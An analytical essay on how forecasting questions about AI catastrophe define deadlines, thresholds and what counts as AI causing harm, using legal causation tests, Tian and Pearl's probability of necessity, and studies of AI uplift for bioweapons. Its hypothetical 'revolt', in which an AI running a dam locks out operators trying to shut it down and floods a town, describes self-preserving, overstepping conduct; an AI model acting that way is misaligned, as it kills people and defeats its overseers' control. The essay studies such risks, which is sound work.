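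The drawback is that someone has to decide when AGI arrived. The arrival date for will_aldred's question comes from a separate Metaculus question. If people disagreed about whether AGI came in 2027 or 2031, their deadlines for extinction would also differ by four years.

Another approach keeps the calendar deadline and asks forecasters to assume that AGI arrives. After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed participants about extinction if AGI had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world just as profoundly. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts:

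| Group | Tournament forecast, by 2100 | If AGI by 2070, by 2100 | If AGI by 2070, by 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 3% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 7% |

The superforecasters' forecast for 2100 more than quadrupled, but this doesn't mean they became more worried. They gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. A 13% chance of a 1% risk contributes 0.13 percentage points, more than half of their original 0.225%. The rest could come from AGI that arrives later, or from AI that falls short of AGI.

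The wording also changed. The tournament question was whether AI would cause extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. The follow-up question was only about the probability of "human extinction", with no further details and no requirement that AI cause it. In the tournament, superforecasters had given a 1% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, so someone who read the follow-up literally could have answered 1% without believing AGI adds any risk. Most people probably understood the question was about AI, since it began with an assumption about AGI, but the change in wording could still explain some of the increase.

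The last column shows a disagreement that doesn't appear in the forecasts for 2100. Extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' forecast but hardly changed the experts'. If the experts' 6% forecast for 2100 reflected a constant annual risk starting in 2070, their forecast for 2200 would be about 24%. They apparently thought that if humanity survived the first few decades with AGI, it would probably be safe.

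### Early causes and late deaths

An AI disaster could also do its damage long before the last deaths. For example, AI systems might start a war in 2060 that destroys the power grid and shuts them down too, after which the survivors dwindle for eight years until fewer than 5,000 are left. This would happen well before the deadline of the XPT's extinction question, which has no counting window. But one part of the question's definition covers events that would not have happened without AI's involvement "within one year prior to the event", and it isn't clear whether the event is the war or the fall below 5,000. If it is the fall, AI's involvement ended seven years too early. A resolver might still answer Yes by calling AI the direct cause of the deaths, which the definition covers separately, without the one-year limit.

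A question writer could avoid some of these problems by requiring only the start of the disaster to fall before the deadline and allowing extra time for the deaths. One Metaculus question is whether extinction will follow within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million by 2100. In November 2025, 44 forecasters gave this a 22% chance. A resolver could check the answer, but might have to wait until 2120.

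No one could do that with the million-year definition of collapse that Rosenberg and colleagues used. The Forecasting Research Institute had wanted a definition closer to Ord's "destruction of humanity's long-term potential", but struggled to write satisfactory resolution criteria for it.

Researchers can't reward accuracy before the answer is known, so for dates after 2030 the XPT scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. Superforecasters did better at this than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so their higher scores may reflect how well they know one another more than how well they can predict 2100.

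## What it means for AI to have caused the harm

A disaster that kills enough people before the deadline counts only if AI caused it, and question writers mean different things by "caused". Some require only that the harm would not have happened without AI. Others require AI to be the main cause, or to have malfunctioned. Three hypothetical floods show where these tests give different results. In each, an AI system running a dam opens the gates at the wrong time, and the flood drowns 10,000 people in the town below.

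- The revolt: the operators try to shut the system down, and it locks them out and opens the gates to stop them.
- The ignored fault: the system misreads a sensor. It had made the same error twice that month, and the operator read the reports and did nothing.
- The doomed town: the system opens the gates because of an error nobody had seen before. An hour later an unrelated earthquake breaks the dam, and that flood would have drowned the same people.

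### Five kinds of cause clause

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which AI is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This is the standard for "factual cause" in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law. A harm can have many factual causes, so AI is a cause in the ignored fault even though the operator was negligent. AI is also a cause in the revolt, but not in the doomed town, because the people there would have died that day anyway.

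But-for causes can be absurdly remote from the harm. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a text for law students, illustrates this with Ray Bradbury's story about a time traveller who kills a prehistoric butterfly and changes the world. Courts therefore also require the cause to be proximate, with no independent act breaking the chain between it and the harm. The revolt meets this requirement. The ignored fault does too, because the operator's negligence came before the system's error and nothing intervened between the error and the deaths.

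The case of the doomed town is harder to classify. The system released the water that killed everyone, so it was the direct cause in the everyday sense. But American courts normally look for a proximate cause only among the factual causes, and the system fails the but-for test for factual cause because the townspeople would have died anyway.

Knobe and Shapiro, in *Proximate Cause Explained*, describe a long dispute among lawyers over proximate cause. Formalists regard it as an objective matter about the world, while realists regard it as a disguised judgment about responsibility. If the realists are right, two resolvers could agree on every fact of a disaster and still resolve a forecasting question about it differently.

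Other question writers require AI to be the main cause. Metaculus's Ragnarök question about an AI failure covers a catastrophe "resulting principally from" the deployment of AI systems. A Manifold market based on questions by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini requires AI to be the "primary cause", and its rules offer legal or moral fault as a way to judge this. If an AI system designs a bridge, nobody reviews the design, and the bridge collapses, the deaths count. The rules treat the deaths differently if a human engineer reviewed the design and knew the AI system was fallible.

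The AI system is the main cause in the revolt, and also in the doomed town, where nothing else contributed to the deaths. In the case of the ignored fault, people could blame either the AI system for opening the gates or the operator for not preventing it.

California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced AI models, has a looser standard. As signed in September 2025, it defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't define "materially contribute". California's standard jury instructions for negligence cases use a similar idea, a "substantial factor", which they describe as more than a remote or trivial one. If "materially contribute" is read the same way, the system materially contributed to the harm in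 the revolt and the ignored fault, and probably in the doomed town.

Still, SB 53 would not cover all three floods. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The list covers the revolt but not a misread sensor. A definition of catastrophe can therefore be fairly narrow even if its standard of causation is loose.

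The remaining kind of clause counts only malfunctions. Metaculus' two questions on AI malfunction, with thresholds of 100 and 1,000 deaths, cover events in which an AI system behaves unexpectedly. They exclude disasters that a human ordered or that came from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. The draft in *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?* covered any event "precipitated by AI", and adding the word "malfunction" removed deliberate misuse.

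Malfunction clauses differ in how they treat negligence. In Manifold's series of markets on death tolls before 2040, the AI must have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgment, and the only exception is for correctly following an authorised human's orders. A fault that the operators ignored would count there, but not in Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, which excludes incidents where the operators "were aware of the risks but ignored them".

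| Test | Revolt | Ignored fault | Doomed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proximate cause | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Main cause | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Materially contribute | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Malfunction only, without negligence | Yes | No | Yes |

All five tests give the same result for the revolt, which is probably the kind of disaster most people imagine when they hear about an AI catastrophe. Their results differ for the other two floods, and the tests can't be ranked from loose to strict. The doomed town passes the "malfunction only" test but fails the "but-for" test, even though "malfunction only" sounds narrower. So when two questions differ only in these clauses, neither covers every case the other does, and either could have the higher probability.

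A question that excludes negligence could leave out a large share of real accidents. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts reported incidents by six mechanisms. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm". A question about malfunctions clearly covers AI failures, but many accidents will involve both a failure and a person who should have caught it.

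Strangely, the exclusion also becomes easier to apply the more warnings there are about a danger, because a disaster that follows warnings is easier to call negligence. AI companies already warn in public that their systems might escape human control. If one of them deployed such a system anyway and it killed a million people, someone betting No in the rogue AI market could argue that this was negligence, since the operators had known of the risk and ignored it. Few people who bet Yes would accept that argument, but it is a fair reading of the rule.

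### Two tests in one definition

The XPT's extinction question combines two of these tests. McCaslin and colleagues say the requirement of a "direct or proximate cause" "encompasses" a but-for test limited to AI's involvement in the year before. Elsewhere they summarise the condition as AI being "a proximate cause". It isn't clear whether the but-for test defines "proximate cause" or is a separate way to qualify.

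Each test covers events that the other misses. Suppose an AI system finds a mineral deposit under the Antarctic ice that no human survey would have found. Within months, miners dig there and release an unknown natural virus that kills nearly everyone. This meets the but-for test, because nobody would have dug there without AI, and AI's involvement was substantial and recent. But few people would call the AI system the proximate cause of the pandemic.

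Suppose a volcanic winter has ruined every harvest and the last 50,000 people are certain to starve. An AI system kills them a month before they would have died. The system directly causes their deaths, but the population would have fallen below 5,000 without it.

Suppose AI had some part in 100 equally likely catastrophes. It was both a but-for cause and a proximate cause in 40 of them, only a but-for cause in 30, only a proximate cause in 10, and neither in 20. An XPT resolver who accepted either test would count 80 catastrophes. One who treated the but-for wording as the whole definition would count 70, and one who looked only for a proximate cause would count 50.

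Manifold's market on $1 billion in losses or 100 lost lives requires an incident to pass both tests. The incident must be a direct consequence of the AI's "decisions, actions or output", and one that would not have happened without AI. If "direct consequence" means about the same as "proximate cause", only 40 of the 100 catastrophes would count. A forecaster with the same beliefs about the future could then give twice as high a probability under the broadest reading of the XPT's wording as under Manifold's.

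The but-for part also covers events that would have been "extremely unlikely" without AI, which adds another difficulty. The XPT's superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, so in their view extinction without AI was unlikely anyway. If a resolver judged the odds as they stood before anything had gone wrong, even an asteroid strike would meet this condition, although it would have been just as unlikely with AI.

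The sensible reading is to hold the other circumstances fixed. If an asteroid is already on its way, for example, the resolver should ask how likely extinction would have been with the asteroid but without AI. The wording doesn't make this explicit, though most forecasters probably assumed it.

### Where the but-for test goes wrong

The doomed town is an example of what philosophers call pre-emption, in which one cause does the damage before another can do the same damage. Under the but-for test, the AI system did not cause the 10,000 drownings, because the earthquake would have done the same damage without it. The earthquake killed nobody, so the test must rule it out too, which leaves the deaths without a cause.

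Overdetermination is a related problem, in which two causes act at once and each is enough alone to produce the harm. Suppose the AI system opens the gates at the moment the earthquake breaks the dam, and either flood would have drowned the town. The town would still have drowned if only one of them had happened, so neither the AI system nor the earthquake passes the but-for test.

Whether AI caused the harm can depend on whether "AI" means one system or all of them. Suppose two companies' AI systems each opened a gate, and each gate released enough water to drown the town. Neither system would be a but-for cause, because the other would still have drowned the town. But AI as a whole would be a but-for cause, because removing both systems would have saved everyone. The XPT's phrase "of AI" fits this broader reading. Someone who bet No would have a stronger case in a market about "the system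 at fault".

The American Law Institute accepts that the but-for standard needs supplementing when several causes are each sufficient. A common solution comes from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and Richard Wright later named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were all actually present and together enough to produce the harm.

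In the overdetermined flood, one such set consists of the AI system opening the gates, a full reservoir and a town downstream. Together these were enough to flood the town, but the other two would not have been enough without the opened gates. So the AI system is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the earthquake.

The repair also gives the natural answer for the doomed town, which is that the AI system, not the earthquake, caused the deaths. The set with the opened gates was complete. A set with the earthquake would need living people in the town when the dam broke, and by then there were none.

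NESS also counts very small contributions as causes. Suppose a flood needs 100 tonnes of water to overtop a wall, and 150 sources each supply one tonne. Removing any one source would not prevent the flood, but each source is a necessary part of some set of exactly 100 that would be enough to cause it. If one source was an AI-controlled pump, then under NESS, AI caused the flood. A question writer using NESS would still need a word such as "substantial" to exclude the pump, and people would then argue about that word.

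### Which world without AI?

The but-for test requires comparing what happened with a world in which AI wasn't involved, and there is more than one such world. In one, the dam's AI system is switched off and nobody takes its place. In others, a human or an older computer program runs the dam. In yet another, nobody ever invented AI, and the dam itself might not exist.

The examples in Manifold's market on $1 billion or 100 lives use two different comparisons. An unintended strike by AI-led military hardware counts only if it wouldn't have happened "if the strike was directed manually", so the comparison is with a human doing the same job. The test for a cyberattack is stricter, because the attack "shouldn't be possible" without AI. If a team of human hackers could have carried out the same attack but would have been very unlikely to try, the attack would fail this test even though it would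 pass an ordinary but-for test.

The but-for test can give different results for individual deaths and for the total death toll. Suppose human drivers would have killed 100 people in a city in a year, but self-driving cars replace them and kill 10, only one of whom would also have died with human drivers. AI has then saved 99 people and killed nine who would otherwise have lived. A resolver who applies the test to each death would find that AI caused nine deaths, while one who applies it to the city's death toll would find that AI caused none, because the toll would have been 90 higher without it.

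Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* avoids the comparison by counting whatever deaths investigators or the press attribute to AI. This makes the market easier to resolve, but it could resolve Yes because of deaths attributed to self-driving cars, even if those cars also saved many lives.

The but-for test is hardest to apply when the comparison is a world in which nobody invented AI. By 2090, that world would differ from the real one in so many ways that nobody could say which wars or epidemics it would have had. The XPT's one-year limit helps because a resolver has to imagine only the last year without AI's involvement, with everything before it unchanged. The limit gives odd results for slow disasters, but without it the test would be almost impossible to apply.

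### The probability that AI was necessary

Often no one will know for certain whether a disaster would have happened without AI. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, give a way to express this uncertainty. Their "probability of necessity" is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both the cause and the harm did occur:

PN = P(no harm without AI | AI was involved and the harm happened).

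Suppose that out of 1,000 dams run by AI systems, six flood a town within ten years, and out of 1,000 similar dams run by people, two do. A rough estimate for any one of the six floods is then

PN = (6 − 2)/6 ≈ 67%.

The idea is that about two of the six floods would also have happened under human control, and AI was necessary for the other four. Epidemiologists use the same ratio to estimate how many cases of a disease are due to an exposure.

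The estimate depends on two assumptions. The dams run by AI systems and by people must be comparable in risk, and AI must never prevent a flood that would have happened under human control. The second assumption is unlikely to hold. AI systems might have prevented both floods that people would have caused and produced six new ones, in which case AI was necessary for all six. Without the second assumption, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 67% to 100%.

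If the numbers were reversed, with two floods at AI-run dams and six at human-run dams, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0% to 100%. Knowing that AI is safer on average therefore isn't enough to determine whether it caused a particular disaster.

Comparing unlike groups can mislead even more, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit about a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients who received the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who didn't. The simple ratio gives (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5%, so the manufacturer seems to have a good defence. But in records of patients who chose for themselves, two of 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who didn't.

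Together, the two sets of data prove that the drug killed both of the patients who took it and died, even though it now appears to save lives. In the trial, 14 in 1,000 patients died without the drug, so 28 of these 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 who died without taking it account for all of those deaths. Nobody who chose the drug would therefore have died without it, and the probability of necessity is 100%. These figures are possible only because terminally ill patients avoided the drug.

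Organisations also choose where to use AI. If cautious governments kept AI away from their most dangerous dams, AI-run dams could have a better record than human-run ones even if AI had caused every flood at the dams it controlled.

A resolver also has to decide how high the probability of necessity must be. In American civil cases the usual standard is "more probable than not". The American Law Institute notes that when the evidence comes from studies of groups, courts have generally let a jury consider the claim if exposure more than doubles the risk, which corresponds to a probability of necessity above 50%. The XPT's standard is much higher. If "extremely unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the probability of necessity must exceed 95%, and AI would have to multiply the risk by more than 20.

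AI tripled the risk at the imaginary dams. That could be enough to win a lawsuit, but not to satisfy a resolver who followed the XPT's wording closely. Dams are also easier to judge than civilisational collapse, because there are thousands of them to compare. Nobody will have statistics on how often civilisations collapse with and without AI, so a resolver would have to rely on a detailed reconstruction of the one collapse that happened.

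### Does the test become trivial?

If AI ends up in every hospital, power station, laboratory and army, it will play some part in every catastrophe. The but-for test might then count all of them as AI catastrophes, and the probability of an AI catastrophe would equal the probability of a catastrophe of any kind.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, panelists who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right. The institute describes the event both as "directly caused by AI" and as "AI-related", and someone who thinks AI is involved in every path could give very different answers depending on which description they used.

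The but-for test has always counted too many things as causes. Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* gives the example of the Big Bang, which is a cause of everything and so "the cause of almost nothing". Tian and Pearl give the example of a fire in a room that needed both a struck match and oxygen to start, so each has a probability of necessity of 100%. If AI becomes as common as oxygen, showing that a catastrophe would not have happened without AI will be just as uninformative.

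AI can be involved in a disaster without being necessary for it. A volcano will erupt whether or not geologists use AI to monitor it. If a shipping company plans its routes with AI and one of its ships carries a natural virus to a new continent, the virus would probably have arrived even if a person had planned the routes. Even if AI is used in everything, it is a but-for cause of everything only if nothing could have taken its place.

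Whether a disaster counts as caused by AI depends largely on what the resolver imagines in AI's place. If it is a competent person or an ordinary program, many disasters would have happened anyway, and the test can exclude them. But if the resolver imagines AI switched off with nothing to replace it, almost nothing in a society that depends on AI would have happened as it did, so nearly every disaster would count. This risk grows over time, because people may lose the ability to do the work themselves, making a competent human replacement harder to imagine.

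The survey gives some evidence that experts aren't yet treating the test as trivial. Supposing rapid progress, the median expert attributed 67% of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI, which is well below 100%. Experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause and a 10% chance of an AI-related one, leaving about 5% for catastrophes without AI. Supposing slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30% and the forecast for an AI-related catastrophe was 2%. That implies a total of about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for catastrophes without AI.

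Most of the increase seems to be risk that the experts thought AI would add, because the remaining non-AI risk hardly changed. It should have shrunk if rapid progress mainly moved other dangers into the AI category. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions. Rapid progress could also raise some non-AI risks, which would hide a shift between the categories.

The XPT allows a similar check. If forecasters counted the same disaster under several headings, such as an AI-designed pathogen under both AI and biology, the separate risks could add up to more than the total. The superforecasters' medians that Hadshar reports for a catastrophe by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and non-human causes such as asteroids add up to about 8%, less than their 9.05% forecast for a catastrophe from any cause. The separate forecasts left out other causes, so some overlap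 is still possible, but it can't have been the main influence on the forecasts.

Tian and Pearl address the oxygen problem by also considering sufficiency, the probability that adding the cause would produce the harm where both were absent. Suppose there is oxygen in 99% of rooms and someone strikes a match in 1% of them. Striking a match in a room where no one had would start a fire 99% of the time, while adding oxygen to a room without it would start one only 1% of the time. An AI system that seizes a dam is like the match, but one that only helped schedule the dam's maintenance is like the oxygen, even if the flood would not have happened without its help.

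A main-cause clause makes the same distinction informally, and it prevents most double counting because a disaster normally has only one principal cause. But people disagree about which cause is principal. On the Ragnarök question, the middle half of Metaculus forecasts ran from 13% to 54% in September 2025. Some of that spread must come from disagreement about AI, but some could come from different ideas of what "principally" excludes.

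### How much the wording changes the answer

Forecasts on existing platforms rarely isolate the effect of a cause clause, because other terms change with it. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, made an estimate that Hadshar lists beside the XPT's catastrophe forecasts. It covers harm only from AI systems that seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives. The revolt might qualify, but a misread sensor never would. He multiplied four probabilities:

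0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%.

These are the chances that such systems become feasible by 2070, that people have strong incentives to build them, that safe versions are much harder to build than ones that are merely attractive to deploy, and that some deployed systems then seek power with serious consequences. The result is higher than the XPT experts' 12% for 2100, despite the narrow cause clause. This is possible because Carlsmith's threshold was about $1 trillion in damage, while the XPT's was the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

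The malfunction questions have the same problem. The forecast for the lower-threshold question was 80%, so excluding misuse and negligence doesn't guarantee a low forecast. The forecast for the higher-threshold question rose from 25% in October 2024, when a Samotsvety forecaster quoted it, to 40% a year later. The cause clause was the same for both forecasts, so it can't explain the rise.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey comes much closer to an experiment, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers different versions of their extinction question. The median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the general one. The group's 2022 survey produced the same two medians from much smaller samples, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference.

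The difference is smaller than a doubling suggests. Most people answer these questions with round numbers like 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the next when a few respondents change their answers. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A median of 10% requires at least half of respondents to answer 10% or higher, so the loss-of-control version can only just have met that threshold.

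People sometimes judge a narrower event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The earthquake made the flood easier to picture, and loss of control may do the same for extinction. Some researchers may also have taken the inability to control AI as given and estimated only how likely extinction would then be. A higher number is a reasonable answer to that conditional question.

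## Weapons and wars in which both people and AI played a part

In the three floods, nobody meant to harm the town, but in many of the AI disasters that people fear, someone would intend the deaths. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts, in which humans either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. The first path is misuse, which means using AI to cause harm intentionally. Some forecasting questions count misuse, some exclude it, and in other cases the question writer never decided.

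### A pathogen designed with AI

Suppose a small group wants to start a pandemic. Its members use an AI system to design a pathogen, then make and release it themselves a few months later. Within two years it kills 900 million people, more than a tenth of humanity.

The question that most clearly includes weapons and wars involving both people and AI is a Manifold market on whether harm "directly attributable to AI" will reach a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts from early 2025, explains that the market can resolve Yes if people misuse AI or use it in a conflict. The market stood at 32% at the time.

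The pandemic would not count, however, under a question by McCaslin and colleagues about whether AI systems will kill more than a million people by 2050, in one incident or several related ones within a year. A panel of experts must also find that the deaths "were not the intention" of any humans with at least nominal control over the AI's relevant decisions, and here the group intended them.

The table applies the main questions to the pandemic. It considers only the connection with AI and ignores thresholds, deadlines and counting windows. (With billions of survivors, the XPT's extinction question would resolve No anyway.)

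| Question | Would the pandemic count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 1 million deaths or $100 billion | Yes | Misuse is enough |
| XPT, fewer than 5,000 people | Probably | The group needed AI and used it recently |
| LEAP, a tenth of humanity | Probably | "AI-related" fits, but "directly caused by AI" might not |
| Metaculus, Ragnarök question on AI failure | Unclear | AI must be the principal cause |
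| Manifold, 1,000 deaths by 2035 | Unclear | The rules mention misuse but require a direct role for AI |
| Manifold, Scrooge McDuck's series | Unclear | The creator hasn't decided |
| Manifold, 5% of humans | Unclear | A user asked and got no answer |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | No | Helping to design a weapon is not enough |
| Manifold, rogue AI | No | The AI was only a tool |
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | No | The AI did what people told it to do |
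| FRI, a million unintended deaths | No | The group intended the deaths |

Some of these answers depend on details that investigators might never learn. The market on $1 billion or 100 lives would count the same pandemic if the group had left the planning to the AI. The resolver would therefore need to know whether the group or the AI did the planning, and the evidence might be in chat logs that the group had deleted.

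Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* is ambiguous about whether deaths count if AI only helped people prepare an attack. It quotes a definition of loss of life that includes the "use or misuse" of technology, but its notes on causality require the AI to be "directly involved in the operational chain of events", for example by controlling a weapon or telling people that it is safe to proceed. Using AI to design a pathogen months before its release is certainly misuse, but it may not be part of the operational chain.

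In Scrooge McDuck's series on Manifold, a trader asked whether a pandemic that killed more than 10 million people would count if it started from a bioweapon that a laboratory had used AI to design. Scrooge McDuck had not decided. He said he would be less inclined to count it if people could easily point to a blunder by the laboratory's workers or managers, and would blame the AI less if the laboratory had a poor safety record. He would be more inclined to count it if the AI's contribution explained why the disease was so infectious and deadly.

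The first two considerations concern accidents, so they don't help much with a deliberate release, but the third does. Without AI, the group might have released a natural strain that killed a million people. If the AI's changes raised the toll to 900 million, there would have been a pandemic either way, but it became a global catastrophe because of the AI.

The series makes an exception for AI that correctly follows an authorised human's orders. A defence ministry might have that authority over its own AI system, while a terrorist cell would not. Read literally, the rule could therefore count a pathogen that terrorists ordered but exclude an identical one that a government ordered.

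Yudkowsky raised the same problem on the Manifold market about AI killing more than 5% of humans. He named a pandemic built with AI as the most likely way to reach that threshold without killing everyone, then asked, "Would that even count?" The one user who replied asked about something else. If four-fifths of the futures that reach the threshold involve such a pandemic, a trader who would pay 5% if those futures count should pay only 1% if they don't.

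### How intentions get lost in the wording

In *Conditional Trees*, some of the ambiguity arose when experts' suggestions were turned into finished questions. One expert suggested at least 10,000 deaths from "an unforeseen accident or malicious actor (including the AI itself)". The finished question is whether AI will be "the cause of death" of 10,000 people within a year before 2070. The expert clearly wanted to include misuse, but a resolver who saw only the finished question would have to guess whether it counts.

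The same expert also suggested that AI might breach the security of a weapon system *or* create a plausible pandemic virus. The finished question requires several developments in cyberattacks *and* a credible report that somebody used AI to create a weapon able to kill 100,000 people. If an AI-designed pathogen killed 900 million people while hackers did little harm, the question would resolve No. If the two halves were independent and each had a 30% chance, requiring both instead of at least one would lower the probability from 51% to 9%.

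A third question directly covers biological weapons developed with AI, but only if a state uses a contagious one in a war between now and 2070 and kills at least 100,000 people with it. AI must have "played a major role" in developing the weapon. Superforecasters would then estimate how many people biological weapons will have killed in war by 2075, and the question resolves Yes only if the 95th percentile of their estimate exceeds 500 million. A terrorist group's pathogen would not count, however many people it killed.

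The exclusion of intended deaths also depends on whose intentions matter. Another question in the study covers accidental deaths, defined as deaths not intended by the groups that designed or deployed the AI. If terrorists tricked a company's chatbot into helping them carry out a massacre, the deaths could count as accidental, because the company designed and deployed the chatbot without intending to kill anyone. The deaths would not count if the terrorists had downloaded a model and run it themselves, because they would then have deployed it.

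An attacker may also intend only some of the deaths it causes. A government might release a pathogen to kill 100,000 enemy soldiers, only for it to spread worldwide and kill another 900 million people. This pandemic could still count under the question on a million unintended deaths, because the government didn't intend those 900 million.

### How much AI adds to the risk of an epidemic

Including misuse matters more if AI makes epidemics much more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute then asked how their forecasts would change under 13 scenarios for the abilities of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots,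 and with various safeguards in place.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, as measured by a written test. If R1 is the risk with this ability and R0 the risk without it, AI's share of the risk is

(R1 − R0)/R1 = (1.5 − 0.3)/1.5 = 80%.

However, 0.3% is not quite the right value for R0. It was the experts' overall forecast, so it already included some chance that AI would have the ability. If that chance was q, then

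0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × R0.

If q were 10%, R0 would be about 0.17% and AI's share would be 89%. If q were above 20%, R0 would have to be negative. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030, so q was probably small and 80% is a reasonable approximation. However, the 80% figure compares a world with stronger AI to one with weaker AI, not to one without AI.

By April 2025, AI had already reached that level: OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team of virologists on the test. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast should then have risen to 1.5%. But experts who see AI pass a test years earlier than they expected may also conclude that the test is a poorer guide to real danger than they had thought.

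AI's share of the risk also depends on safeguards. In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median forecast was 1.25%. The forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. With the same 0.3% baseline, AI's share drops from 76% to 25%, although the AI is equally capable in both cases.

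*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* arrives at a similar share with a model based on historical cases and expert judgment. It considers only lone attackers, and estimates that their chance of causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year if AI helps them plan an attack and enables another 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. AI would then account for 85% of the risk. The report puts the extra risk at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which works out at about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A tenth of humanity is nearly 600 times as many, so neither study is really about a pandemic on the scale of the LEAP question.

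Evidence from a physical laboratory suggests a smaller effect, at least for beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading LLMs of the time, without the LLMs' usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy.

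Four of the 77 participants with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with LLMs also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

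By the same formula, LLMs account for 30% of successes if they make success 1.42 times as likely, and for 62% at the top of the range. To account for 80%, they would have to make success five times as likely.

The trial doesn't refute the experts' forecasts, because success at one laboratory task is not the same as an epidemic. Small advantages could multiply over several stages. If an attack had five independent stages and AI made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be almost six times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of this, since the group with LLMs did slightly worse on the full sequence of core tasks. But it tested only beginners, and its models were from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best. AI might help trained biologists more, or encourage more people to attempt an attack.

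The trial weakens the inference that an AI that does well on a written test can help someone make a working virus. By the time the trial began, AI could already match expert virologists on written tests, but beginners with access to it could rarely do the practical work.

### From a share of the risk to one pandemic

Even if the 80% were exact, a resolver couldn't use it to determine whether AI caused the pandemic that happened. At 1.5% a year, 1,000 possible versions of 2028 would contain 15 epidemics. If 80% of the risk is due to AI, three of these would have happened without it. Suppose professional laboratories caused five of the 15, including those three, and amateurs caused the other ten. AI was then necessary for two of the five laboratory epidemics and all ten amateur ones. The probability that AI was necessary is still 80% on average, but it is 40% for an epidemic from a laboratory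 and 100% for one from an amateur.

Investigators would usually learn more than that. If they traced the pathogen to scientists who had never used AI, the probability would fall close to zero, whatever the average was. If they found that a student with no training had asked a chatbot for help at every step, it would be close to 100%.

The study's share also counts epidemics without considering their size. Suppose a group would have caused an epidemic with 200,000 deaths without AI, but with AI's help it kills 900 million people. Either case counts as one epidemic above the study's threshold, so AI adds nothing to the yearly risk as the institute measured it, even though AI turned the epidemic into a global catastrophe.

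A resolver who was certain that AI had been necessary would still have to apply the cause clause. Even if both resolvers agreed on every fact about the group's pandemic, the market on a million deaths or $100 billion would resolve to Yes and the rogue AI market to No.

### Four ways to a nuclear war

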